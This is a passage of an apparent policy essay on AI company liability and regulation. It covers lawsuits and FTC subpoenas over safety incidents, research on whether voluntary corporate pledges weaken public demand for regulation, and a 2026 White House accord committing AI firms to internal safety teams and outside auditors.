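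In these cases, OpenAI can cite its notices about mistakes as evidence that it never promised perfect answers. The states can reply that a company shouldn't advertise reliability prominently and then disclaim it in fine print, which is usually the rule under American consumer protection law.

The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, is investigating too. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios then reported that the agency wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic has said the investigation could force it to change how it designs its models.

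These events are evidence against the strongest version of the worry, that a public that blames users will leave companies alone. But blaming users might still have delayed the suits or led the plaintiffs to ask for less. The misuse defence could also still protect OpenAI in court, by defeating the suits or reducing what the company pays the Raines and the other families.

### Can companies prevent regulation by behaving well?

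Companies can also offer to take responsibility themselves. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether such offers weaken demand for laws, using experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. Even fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

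Later experiments found much smaller effects. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two studies with more than 2,800 people, chosen to resemble the American population. In the first, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges to reduce plastic waste. Separately, some learned that Coca-Cola supported a proposed bottle deposit law, some that it opposed the law, and some nothing about its position. The pledges had no significant effect on support for the law. They improved people's opinion of the company's morals and credibility, but didn't make its position on the law more persuasive.

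For the second study, the researchers chose insecticides that harm bees, a subject on which few people have firm views. They showed some participants material about Walmart's efforts to reduce the use of these insecticides, backed by an environmental group. Support for regulation rose by about three points out of 100. People who had read the material were more likely to think that the problem was already being solved, which was associated with lower support, but less likely to think that Walmart would fight the rules, which was associated with higher support. The researchers then repeated Malhotra and colleagues' test of an industry-wide programme. They found no effect in the full sample, but support fell by less than two points among participants who had understood what the companies were doing.

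*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) also found that companies' changes to their own practices could raise support for laws requiring the same changes, depending on people's politics. Together, these studies make it unlikely that a company's pledge greatly reduces public support for regulation. The larger drops in support in the green-energy nudge experiments may not predict how people react to corporate promises, perhaps because people trust a government programme more than a company's word.

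The most important current example in AI is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

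The accord resembles the industry-wide programmes that had the largest effect in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments. It could be even more reassuring than those programmes because the president backed it and the White House announced the deadlines. Some people may already think of it as regulation. But if an auditor reported that a company had failed to meet the standards, supporters of a binding law would have a new argument, and the Federal Trade Commission could have grounds for a deception case if the company had broken a public promise.

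Officials may be easier to satisfy than voters. Malhotra and colleagues found an effect on officials, while Kim and colleagues tested only the public, so Kim's reassuring results don't settle how the accord will affect Congress. So far the accord has not stopped members from proposing laws, but any bills still pending will lapse when the session ends on 3 January, four weeks before the standards are due. Legislators who want to reintroduce them will then have to explain why the companies' own standards are not enough.
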